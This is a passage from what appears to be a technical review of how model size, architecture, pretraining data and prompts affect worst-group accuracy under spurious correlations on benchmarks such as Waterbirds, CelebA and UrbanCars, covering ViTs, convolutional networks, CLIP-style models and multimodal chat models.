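The collapse of upsampling on CelebA looks like the same problem in a modern pretrained network. Repeating or upweighting rare images stops working once the network can memorize them, but removing common images still works. LaBonte and colleagues balanced classes rather than groups, so this is only a parallel, but it is what we would expect from the simplified model.

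Starting weights matter because they change how reliable the core feature is. In the simplified model, suppose a larger pretrained backbone halves $\sigma_{\text{core}}$ from 1 to 0.5. The bird then points to the wrong class in 2.3% of images instead of 16%, while the background is wrong in 5%. Relying on the bird now leaves fewer exceptions to fit than relying on the background, so overparameterization stops hurting. A network trained from random weights on 4,795 images doesn't get this improvement at any size, which would explain the flat results from scratch. LaBonte and colleagues suggest a similar possible explanation for why results on Waterbirds and CelebA kept improving, but nobody has measured these noise levels in real backbones of different sizes.

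Balancing the classes removes a source of error that a larger model can't fix. A ResNet-152 that rarely predicts "blond" does as badly on blond men as a ResNet-18 that rarely does. Even with balanced classes, ERM still somewhat favors using the background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that a regression model trained with ERM faces a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so some reliance can improve predictions on data like the training set.

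### Larger self-supervised and image-text models

Newer backbones cover a much wider range of sizes. *$A^2$* (2026), which is mainly about how well self-supervised transformers locate objects, reports Waterbirds results for four sizes of DINOv2, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The last column gives the WGA predicted from average accuracy by the trend $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{WGA})=\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Avg})-0.6$, with the 0.6 fitted to these four models.

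| DINOv2 backbone | Parameters (millions) | Average (%) | WGA (%) | Predicted WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 | 88.7 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 94.4 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| ViT-L | 300 | 96.9 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| ViT-G | 1,100 | 97.8 | 92.8 | 92.1 |

WGA rises by 20 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the worst-group gap shrinks from 16 points to 5. But all four models lie within a point of the trend, so size adds almost no effective robustness here. As with the linear probes on SWAG features, this evidence is weaker if the average accuracy is an unweighted mean over the test images.

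Cropping the image to its center, where the bird usually is, raised worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7% for the ViT-S and from 92.8% to 94.9% for the ViT-G. The ViT-S gained more from the crop, but only about half as much as it would from moving up one size to the ViT-B.

Size also matters less when the training method already suppresses the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tested its BAP method on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has the matching background. With CLIP backbones, WGA was 90.6% for a ViT-B/16, 93.7% for a ViT-L/14 and 94.0% for a ViT-H/14. With SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model, it was 92.4%, 95.3% and 95.6% for the same sizes. Nearly all of the gain comes from moving from base to large, and the difference between large and huge is within the variation between runs. These results are for trained classifiers. For zero-shot models, *Scaling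 Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) found that the benefit of size becomes unreliable when several spurious attributes conflict with the label.

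## Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Vision transformers, such as the SWAG ViT-H/14 and the larger DINOv2 models, have many of the highest scores so far. These models were also pretrained on very large datasets, so their scores can't show whether the architecture helped.

There is a plausible argument for either answer. A convolutional layer combines only neighboring parts of an image and treats every location alike, which suits photographs and leaves the network less to learn. A vision transformer assumes much less about images. Its first layer can already relate a beak to a distant clump of bamboo, which might help it find the bird or might help it learn to predict "landbird" from the bamboo.

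### Transformers against BiT

The dispute began with *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022). They fine-tuned ViTs and BiT networks on Waterbirds with ERM. Their main comparison averages three runs and uses only backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-1k, they used DeiT, which has ViT's architecture but a different pretraining recipe. BiT's R50x3 is a ResNet-50 with layers three times the usual width.

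The last column is a consistency score, which comes from a separate test of how often a new background changes the prediction.

| Backbone | Pretraining dataset | Parameters (millions) | Average (%) | WGA (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 86.1 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-21k | 21.8 | 96.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | ImageNet-21k | 5.6 | 89.5 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
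| BiT R50x3 | ImageNet-21k | 211 | 94.9 | 80.5 | 92.9 |
| BiT R101x1 | ImageNet-21k | 42.5 | 94.1 | 77.5 | 92.2 |
| BiT R50x1 | ImageNet-21k | 23.5 | 92.1 | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 86.1 | 85.9 | 44.6 | 71.9 |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet-1k | 21.8 | 84.5 | 46.7 | 74.3 |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | ImageNet-1k | 5.6 | 83.4 | 41.8 | 71.1 |
| BiT R50x3 | ImageNet-1k | 211 | 87.0 | 60.3 | 77.8 |
| BiT R101x1 | ImageNet-1k | 42.5 | 87.3 | 64.9 | 80.8 |
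| BiT R50x1 | ImageNet-1k | 23.5 | 86.3 | 63.5 | 78.7 |

With ImageNet-21k weights, the ViT-B beats the largest BiT by almost nine points, although the BiT has more than twice as many parameters. The standard deviation over the ViT-B's three runs was two points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The ViT-Ti has the lowest WGA of the six and was the only one that failed to fit the training set, which Ghosal and colleagues attribute to its small size.

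With ImageNet-1k weights, the order reverses, and every BiT beats every DeiT by at least 13 points. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that transformers are more likely to memorize the spurious pattern when pretraining is limited because they lack convolutional networks' built-in assumptions.

That explanation depends on DeiT being comparable to a ViT with less pretraining data. But DeiT's developers made up for the smaller dataset with much heavier data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. The 45-point gap between DeiT-B and ViT-B therefore reflects both the dataset and the training recipe. The BiT comparison better isolates the effect of the dataset because both sets of weights come from the same model family.

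### The CelebA result is for grey hair

Ghosal and colleagues also report a WGA of 94.1% for the ViT-B on CelebA, about twice the usual ERM score, but their task was to recognize grey hair, not blond hair. Of the 4,010 images of grey-haired people in their training set, 3,208 show men and about 800 show women. The correlation with gender is also weaker than in the blond-hair task.

This task is also easy for the convolutional networks. The three BiTs reach 87.7% to 89.8%, compared with 88.6% to 94.1% for the ViTs, so the best ViT scores about four points higher than the best BiT. These scores are not comparable with results for blond hair.

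The journal version of *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) uses the same grey-hair task as the preprint but reports different scores for some of the networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k. BiT R50x1 had a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% in the preprint, three points above the same model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but 83.1% in the journal, almost five points below it. The two versions therefore support opposite conclusions about whether a larger pretraining dataset helps a small BiT on this task.

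### Is attention the reason?

Ghosal and colleagues explain the ViT's advantage by its global attention, and they support this with several experiments.

For the consistency test, they pasted each bird onto a water scene and onto a land scene, and checked whether the classifier gave both pictures the same label. If $x_i$ is one picture and $\bar x_i$ is the same bird on the other background, the score is

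$$\text{consistency}(f)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i]\,\mathbf 1[f(\bar x_i)=f(x_i)]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

A classifier that used only the background would score zero on consistency. Consistency is only informative alongside accuracy, because a classifier that always answered "landbird" would score 100%.

The best ViT and the best BiT score almost the same on this test, at 93.9% and 92.9%. Since changing the background misleads the two networks about equally often, much of the ViT's nine-point lead in WGA may come from recognizing birds better. But about three quarters of the birds are landbirds, so a network could often mislabel waterbirds in forests and still score high. The test also probably includes the 4,795 birds that the networks saw during fine-tuning, since its 11,788 pairs equal the number of birds in the training, validation and test sets combined.

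The ViTs have a much larger lead on a test that uses scenery without birds. Ghosal and colleagues fed the fine-tuned networks empty land and water scenes and used the energy score, a measure of confidence computed from a classifier's outputs, to tell these scenes from real Waterbirds images. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a random bird picture gets a higher confidence score than a random empty scene, so 50% is chance. The ViT-B reached 91.0% and BiT R50x3 59.0%, so BiT was about as confident about an empty scene as about a bird. The ViT-Ti reached 71.6%, well above all three BiTs, although its WGA was lower than any of theirs, so a network that is better at detecting missing birds is evidently not always better at labeling birds correctly.

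Ghosal and colleagues also mapped attention in the ViT-B. They multiplied the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch draws on the others. In their example images, patches from all over the image attended most to the beak, claws and plumage, even for a waterbird on land. In the journal version, the ViT-Ti attended to the bird in majority images and to the background in minority images. These maps are consistent with the scores, but they cover only a few images. The ViT-Ti also has global attention, so global attention doesn't guarantee that a model attends to the bird.

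In the most direct test, Ghosal and colleagues let each patch attend only to patches within a set distance, while the class token, the extra vector a ViT uses to make its prediction, could still attend to all patches. WGA and consistency fell steadily as they shortened the distance. At a distance of two, the network mislabeled every image in the smallest group.

However, they restricted attention only at test time, after fine-tuning with full attention. A network that loses connections it learned to use will do worse, whatever those connections were for. The experiment shows that this ViT-B depends on long-range attention, but not that a network trained with local attention would rely more on the background. To test that, researchers would have to restrict attention during training as well.

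Swin comes close to that experiment because it computes attention within small windows in both training and testing. With ImageNet-21k weights, Ghosal and Li measured a WGA of 87.5% for Swin-Base and 82.5% for DeiT-III Base, a transformer of about the same size with global attention. Swin shifts its windows between layers, so information still spreads across the image, and the two networks also differ in their pretraining recipes. Even so, Swin's higher WGA suggests that robustness on Waterbirds doesn't require global attention in every layer. Ghosal and Li left the restricted-attention experiment out of the journal version. In its abstract, they attribute robustness to model size and pretraining data, and no longer describe ViTs as more robust than convolutional networks.

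### Convolutional networks with similar scores

Izmailov and colleagues responded to the preprint with results from a convolutional network. Their ConvNeXt Large reached 88.9% on Waterbirds, 0.4 points below the ViT-B, and this gap is well within the variation between the ViT-B's runs. Across their 78 models, they saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

The ConvNeXt result shows that a network does not need attention to do well on this benchmark. The lack of a general difference between transformers and convolutional networks is weaker evidence. Izmailov and colleagues expected better tuning to help the ViTs most, so a real advantage for transformers might not have shown up in their comparison.

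Ghosal and Li make a broader comparison, with both ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k weights for each family. DeiT-III is a later recipe for training plain ViTs that also uses strong augmentation. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Backbone | Type | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III Base | Transformer | 69.6 | 82.5 |
| DeiT-III Medium | Transformer | 69.8 | 80.8 |
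| DeiT-III Small | Transformer | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| Swin-Small | Transformer | 62.5 | 83.2 |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer | 50.7 | 78.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 67.6 | 74.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 63.2 | 69.6 |

The reversal with ImageNet-1k weights largely disappears here. DeiT-III Base scores 25 points higher than DeiT-B, although the two models are almost the same size and were pretrained on the same dataset. DeiT-III Base and Medium also beat every BiT and ConvNeXt with ImageNet-1k weights. The low DeiT scores in the preprint therefore come from DeiT's training recipe at least as much as from any weakness of transformers with little pretraining data.

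Transformers do gain more on average from the larger dataset. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k adds an average of 18 points for the six transformers (DeiT-III and Swin) and 11 points for the six convolutional networks (BiT and ConvNeXt). Most of the difference comes from Swin, which gains 21 to 28 points, while DeiT-III gains about as much as the smaller BiTs.

Pretraining data also changes the effect of size. With ImageNet-21k weights, WGA rises with size in all five families that Ghosal and Li tested. With ImageNet-1k weights, the second-largest network has the highest WGA in all seven families, including the transformer families DeiT, PVT and RVT, the last of which was designed to be robust to corrupted images and adversarial attacks. The largest network trails by less than five points each time, and often by less than one, so no single case is strong evidence, but the same pattern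 in every family is unlikely to be chance. It also fits the simplified model of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, in which extra size hurts unless the features are good.

Average accuracy accounts for much of the remaining difference between architectures. The trend $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{WGA})=\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Avg})-0.73$, fitted to the 15 ImageNet-21k networks in the two tables, is within four points of every network's WGA. It predicts a WGA of 87% for the ViT-B and 82% for BiT R50x3, which accounts for five of the nine points between them. Relative to this trend, the transformers' WGA is on average about two points higher than the convolutional networks'. This is a small amount of effective robustness, and the average accuracies used to calculate it are almost certainly unweighted.

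### Different winners on different datasets

Yang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B on Waterbirds, CheXpert and NICO++, and concluded that the best architecture depends on the dataset. ResNets tended to do better on Waterbirds and CheXpert, and ViTs on NICO++.

Their results also depend on the pretraining data. With supervised ImageNet-1k weights and group labels for model selection, the ResNet-50 beats the ViT-B on all three datasets, by 25 points on Waterbirds, 19 on CheXpert and five on NICO++. With ImageNet-21k weights, the ResNet-50's lead shrinks to five points on Waterbirds and four on CheXpert, and the ViT-B leads by eight on NICO++. The smaller differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but the gaps on all three datasets shift toward the transformer. The group-balanced experiments of Liu, Xu and colleagues on Waterbirds show the same shift.

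*Battle of the Backbones*, by Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, found a similar pattern on other tasks. It compared publicly available backbones in more than 1,500 training runs covering classification, object detection, image retrieval and shifted test sets, with an equally large hyperparameter search for each backbone. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets performed best on most of the tasks, while ViTs were more sensitive to the amount of pretraining data and the number of parameters. The study didn't measure worst-group accuracy and excluded architectures larger than ConvNeXt-Base, so its ranking is weak evidence about the very large transformers that lead on Waterbirds.

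### Why one ViT-B scores 89.3% and another 69.9%

Ghosal et al. and Yang et al. both fine-tuned a ViT-B with ImageNet-21k weights on Waterbirds using ERM, but their scores differ by 19 points. That gap is larger than the gap between the ViT-B and any BiT with ImageNet-21k weights. The ViT-B scored higher than the convolutional networks in Ghosal et al. but lower than a ResNet-50 in Yang et al.

The table lists the settings the two teams report. Yang and colleagues give their search ranges for ResNets and presumably used the same ones for the ViT-B.

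| Setting | Ghosal and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image size (pixels) | 384 × 384 | 224 × 224 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | SGD with momentum |
| Learning rate | 0.03, with warm-up and gradual decay | Searched between 0.0001 and 0.01 |
| Images per batch | 512 | Searched between 64 and 128 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The type of optimizer is the same, so it can't explain the gap. The learning rates look very different, but Ghosal and colleagues also used batches four to eight times as large, and larger batches generally call for higher learning rates. Their warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and their limit on the size of each update may matter more, because both help keep large early updates from damaging the pretrained weights.

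Training length is also an unlikely cause. Ghosal and colleagues tracked a ViT-S during fine-tuning and found that average test accuracy stopped improving after about 30 passes through the data, while accuracy on minority images improved until about 50. Stopping at 30 passes would therefore lower worst-group accuracy without lowering the average. But Yang and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps, which is at least 67 passes and should be enough.

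Yang and colleagues used the validation images to select which checkpoint, or saved version of the network, to report, whereas Ghosal and colleagues describe a fixed schedule. This difference should favor Yang and colleagues. Both of their selection rules gave the same score, so the low result doesn't come from a poor rule.

The main remaining explanations are image size and starting weights. Larger images give the network 576 patches of 16×16 pixels instead of 196, so a small bird covers more of them. Several public ViT-Bs are labeled ImageNet-21k but were trained with different amounts of augmentation and regularization, so the two teams may well have started from different weights. Neither team changed these factors one at a time on the ViT-B, so how much each contributed is unknown.

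The two studies' convolutional scores agree much better. With ImageNet-21k weights, BiT R50x1 reaches 75.1% in Ghosal and colleagues' study, and the ResNet-50 reaches 74.5% in Yang and colleagues'. The close match is partly luck, because these are different versions of the ResNet-50, but it suggests that the training recipe mattered more for the transformer in this case.

Convolutional networks can be just as sensitive to other choices. Ghosal and Li tried CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. It raised the WGA of a DeiT-III Small with ImageNet-21k weights from 76.2% to 77.6%, but cut that of BiT R50x1 from 75.1% to 40.8%. A pasted rectangle can contain only forest and still carry part of a "landbird" label, which may teach the network to associate the background with the class. RandAugment, which applies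 random changes such as rotations and color shifts, raised the DeiT-III Small to 81.2% and BiT to 78.7%. The transformer's lead was therefore about one point with the default recipe, 37 points with CutMix and about 2.5 points with RandAugment.

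## Among vision-language models, does size or training data matter more?

Much of the disagreement between studies of trained classifiers comes from differences in their fine-tuning recipes. Zero-shot classification involves no fine-tuning, and every model gets the same test images and prompts, so differences in worst-group accuracy come from the network and its pretraining. Very large comparisons are also practical because testing another model requires no training.

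In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos compared 194 public image-text models. They concluded that increasing model size stops improving worst-group accuracy when images contain two spurious attributes, while more and better pretraining data keeps improving it. The conclusion about size mostly holds up, but the evidence on data is more mixed than their averages suggest.

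### UrbanCars and its two spurious attributes

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars because Waterbirds has a single spurious attribute, while real photographs contain many. The task is to classify cars as "urban" models, such as sedans and hatchbacks, or "country" models, such as pickups and vans. Each image is a composite, with a car in the center of a scene and another object on its right. Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include traffic lights and parking meters. Country scenes are forest, field and desert roads, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

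UrbanCars has eight groups, formed by combining two classes, two backgrounds and two kinds of object. In the training set, the background matches the class in 95% of images, and the object independently matches it in 95%. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, and neither matches in 0.25%. Each class has 4,000 training images, so ten show a sedan in the country next to a farm animal. Because the classes are the same size, UrbanCars lacks the class imbalance that complicates CelebA.

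An ERM-trained ResNet-50 reaches 97.6% average accuracy when each group is weighted by its share of the training data, according to the paper's supplement. Its accuracy is 15 points lower on cars where only the background is wrong, 11 points lower where only the object is wrong, and 69 points lower, at about 28%, where both are wrong. When only one cue is wrong, the other still points to the right class and partly makes up for it.

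### What correlates with worst-group accuracy

Sarridis and colleagues tested models from OpenCLIP, a public repository. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were pretrained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. For each model, they measured average accuracy on ImageNet and WGA on CelebA's blond-hair task and on UrbanCars.

On UrbanCars, their prompts use types of car ("a photo of a sedan car", "a photo of a pickup car") rather than the words "urban" and "country", which could match the scenery. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

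| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of pretraining dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Patch width | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

All the correlations are weaker on UrbanCars than on ImageNet, but the correlation with parameter count nearly vanishes, while the correlation with dataset size falls by less than a third.

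ImageNet accuracy correlates with WGA at 0.68 on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% have UrbanCars WGAs of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to protect the worst group on UrbanCars. These figures can't show effective robustness, though, because Sarridis and colleagues don't report average accuracy on CelebA or UrbanCars.

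### Changing only the size

These correlations mix size with other properties, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models within 11 groups. The models in each group share an architecture family, dataset, resolution and patch width, and differ only in backbone size. One group contains four CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, listed here from smallest to largest.

| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CelebA WGA (%) | UrbanCars WGA (%) |
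|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 75.2 | 83.3 | 72.8 |
| ViT-H | 77.9 | 84.4 | 48.8 |
| ViT-g | 77.5 | 78.9 | 70.0 |
| ViT-bigG | 80.1 | 87.6 | 78.4 |

ImageNet accuracy rises by five points from the smallest model, ViT-L, to the largest, ViT-bigG. UrbanCars WGA drops by 24 points from ViT-L to ViT-H, then gains 30 points by ViT-bigG, ending 5.6 points above its starting value. The apparent effect of size therefore depends on which two models are compared. Sarridis and colleagues count every pair of sizes in a group, so this group has six comparisons, with an average gain of 6.3 points on UrbanCars.

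Across all 26 comparisons, a larger backbone raises ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average, with gains in 25 cases. On CelebA, it lowers worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on average, with 10 gains and 16 losses. On UrbanCars, it lowers worst-group accuracy by 4.2 points on average, with 12 gains, 13 losses and one tie.

On UrbanCars, the 26 changes average −4.2 points with a standard deviation of 24, so the average could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that greater size lowers WGA. The pairs also overlap, which makes the estimate even less certain. Most of the losses come from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two related Google families, in which all five steps from a base to a large backbone lower WGA, by 10 to 48 points. In the other six groups, going from the smallest model to the largest raises WGA by six to eight points in four, leaves it unchanged in one and lowers it by 46 points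 in one.

Results for larger SigLIP models are also mixed. A SigLIP model with a 400-million-parameter image backbone, larger than ViT-L, has the highest WGA of all 194 models on both CelebA (89.2%) and UrbanCars (86.4%). A SigLIP 2 model with the same backbone size, image resolution and dataset scores 48.8% on UrbanCars.

### Why the UrbanCars scores jump around

The test groups are small, but that explains only a little of the variation. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 500 test images, or about 62 per group. Sarridis and colleagues probably used 1,000, or 125 per group, because most of the published scores are multiples of 0.8%, which is one image in 125. The standard error at a WGA of 60% is then about four points, which could produce a difference of five or ten points between two models, but not one of 48.

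The big jumps more likely come from a misplaced boundary between the two classes. UrbanCars has only two classes, so the SigLIP 2 model that scores 34.4% does worse than chance on one group. A model that predicts "sedan" too often will mislabel many country cars, especially those with a city background and a traffic light. The prompts set the class boundary in a zero-shot model, as they did for blond hair in CelebA.

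The prompts also describe the country class poorly. Of the 68 car models in the supplement's list of country cars, half are SUVs, about a fifth are vans and one is an Aston Martin convertible, but the prompts for that class mention only trucks, jeeps and pickups. An image of a minivan may be closer to "compact" than to "pickup", regardless of the background.

Sarridis and colleagues also tested the 80 prompt templates commonly used for ImageNet. With these prompts, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars WGA rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation between dataset size and UrbanCars WGA rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Model size therefore has a weak relation with WGA, and dataset size still has a stronger one.

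### Is curated data better?

Sarridis and colleagues also found that models pretrained on DFNDR-2B, which a filtering network selected from web data, average 78.7% on UrbanCars. Models pretrained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they class as unfiltered, average 54.1%. They attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone.

These averages mix architectures. DFNDR-2B comes from the same paper as MobileCLIP2, a family of compact models that averages 80.1% on UrbanCars, so the dataset's average largely reflects that family. The CommonCrawl average covers five models: the two ViT-B models score about 70%, ViT-L 48.0%, ViT-H 26.8% and ViT-bigG 55.6%. DFNDR-2B's lead over the CommonCrawl ViT-B models alone is smaller, at about nine points.

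Results differ for other pairs of datasets. MetaCLIP-400M, a curated dataset, averages 47.5% on UrbanCars, compared with 60.3% for the loosely filtered LAION-400M. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B are the same size and come from the same web collection, but only DataComp-1B is filtered. Both average 62.0% on UrbanCars, while on CelebA DataComp-1B scores 81.1% and CommonPool-1B scores 52.7%.

Comparing the same backbone across datasets is more informative. The next table does this for ViT-B at two patch sizes, using scores from Sarridis and colleagues' patch-size comparison.

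| Pretraining dataset | UrbanCars WGA, ViT-B/32 | UrbanCars WGA, ViT-B/16 | CelebA WGA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA WGA, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 29.6 | 51.2 | 75.8 | 72.2 |
| LAION-400M | 52.0 | 66.4 | 81.9 | 77.4 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 54.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| DataComp-1B | 70.4 | 61.2 | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| LAION-2B | 66.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 69.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 69.4 |

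With ViT-B/32, the three datasets of a billion pairs or more beat the three smaller ones by an average of 23 points on UrbanCars. With ViT-B/16, their lead is under four points. On CelebA it is two points or less, so the correlation of 0.57 between dataset size and CelebA worst-group accuracy must come from other models in the collection. Part of it probably comes from models pretrained on very small datasets. Those pretrained on the 13 million pairs of CommonPool-13M classify only 3.8% of ImageNet images correctly, and they would do badly on any group.

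CommonCrawl-2.5B ranks first or second on UrbanCars in both ViT-B columns. Its poor average comes entirely from the larger backbones, so the effects of size and data can't be separated for this dataset.

The source of the training data may matter more than its quantity. *Data Matters Most* (2025), an audit of gender and racial bias in CLIP-style models, found that larger models and datasets are not automatically fairer, and that the data source has the largest influence on bias. The audit measured social bias rather than worst-group accuracy.

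A spurious attribute can persist in a dataset of billions of images. Many carton photographs in both ImageNet and LAION carry a Chinese watermark. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every ImageNet validation image, the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP models on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. The ViT-H/14 pretrained on LAION-2B, which had the largest backbone and the most data in that comparison, gained 16 points. Collecting more images from the web doesn't remove a pattern that is common there. Overall, though, the watermark lowered these CLIP models' ImageNet accuracy by only four to five points, compared with 27 for a ResNet-50, so the larger models depend on it much less.

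### Patch size and resolution

A ViT with 32-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches, and one with 16-pixel patches divides it into 196. The car in an UrbanCars image fits in a square half as wide as the picture, so it covers about 12 large patches or 49 small ones. The object beside it covers about three large patches or 12 small ones.

Sarridis and colleagues found that larger patches lowered worst-group accuracy (WGA) on UrbanCars in six of seven matched pairs, with an average drop of 6.8 points across all seven. On CelebA, where the face fills the picture, larger patches raised WGA by 1.6 points.

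The average for UrbanCars obscures a difference between pretraining datasets. The three models pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs lose 14 to 22 points with the larger patches. Of the four pretrained on a billion pairs or more, three lose one or two points and one gains nine. Smaller patches therefore seem to matter mainly when pretraining data is limited, although seven comparisons are too few to establish that. In the comparison with the nine-point gain, the larger-patch model also scores higher on ImageNet, which suggests that the two models differ in more than patch size.

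Higher resolution helps a little. Over 25 matched comparisons, it raises UrbanCars WGA by 3.4 points and ImageNet accuracy by 1.7, but lowers CelebA WGA by 0.3. The UrbanCars gain varies from almost ten points when going from 256 to 384 pixels to none when going from 224 to 384.

### The wrong object does more harm than the wrong background

Sarridis and colleagues also split the UrbanCars images by which attributes conflict with the class and correlated accuracy on each subset with model size and dataset size.

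| Images | Correlation with model size | Correlation with dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the class | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They conclude that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps when the context is right and fails when several cues are wrong. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that size helps about as much with a wrong background as with a right one, but only half as much when a cow stands next to the sedan. A larger model may recognize the cow more reliably, which would give the cow more influence on how well the image matches the prompt, but nobody has tested this.

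The study leaves out Waterbirds, where the background is the only misleading feature, so these numbers give some reason to expect that size would help there. Other zero-shot results are mixed. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports sharp drops on landbirds over water and waterbirds on land for every CLIP transformer it covers. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* gives a WGA of 47.2% for a zero-shot CLIP ConvNeXt, and among OpenAI's own models the largest transformer did worst. But *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* found that both larger models and higher-quality data reduce CLIP's errors on animals photographed in unusual surroundings. It also found that those backgrounds hurt ImageNet models less than CLIP models.

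### Multimodal chat models

The 194 models have at most 3.6 billion parameters each. Multimodal chat models, which answer questions about images in text, can be far larger. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested 12 of them, with 4 to 109 billion parameters, on Waterbirds and other datasets without further training.

They split the Waterbirds test images by background only, so each of their two groups mixes waterbirds and landbirds, and their "worst group" differs from the one used for WGA. The best model on their measure, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, labels 91.3% of the images correctly on its worse background. If all of its errors there were on the 642 waterbirds, its accuracy on them would be 61%, so its true WGA is between 61% and 91%.

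Tan and colleagues also report a more informative measure, an equalized odds score, which reaches 100 when the background makes no difference to a model's accuracy on either class. The table gives both measures for two kinds of prompt, a question with two allowed answers and a request to describe the bird. For the second, Tan and colleagues searched the description for species names and words such as "waterfowl".

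| Model | Parameters (billions) | Two answers: worse background (%) | Two answers: equalized odds | Description: worse background (%) | Description: equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 75.6 | 63.2 | 76.5 | 80.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13 | 76.1 | 65.5 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 34 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 | 90.5 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
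| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 92.0 | 89.3 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 89.0 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 | 63.4 | 71.5 | 93.9 | 96.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 92.9 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't reliably close gaps between groups and that switching to another model family helps more. The Waterbirds results fit the second claim well, since Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters beats Llama 3.2 with 90 billion by 27 points on the worse background. But when only two answers are allowed, the equalized odds score rises with every increase in size in all four families, so larger chat models do depend less on the background in this dataset.

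That trend disappears when the models are asked to describe the bird instead. Changing the question raises the 11-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on the worse background by 29 points, while increasing its size to 90 billion parameters adds less than two. A description lets the model say "albatross" without deciding whether an albatross counts as a "waterbird", so some errors in the first format probably come from the category names. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that studies of chat models as classifiers reach conflicting conclusions because their test protocols inflate or understate performance.

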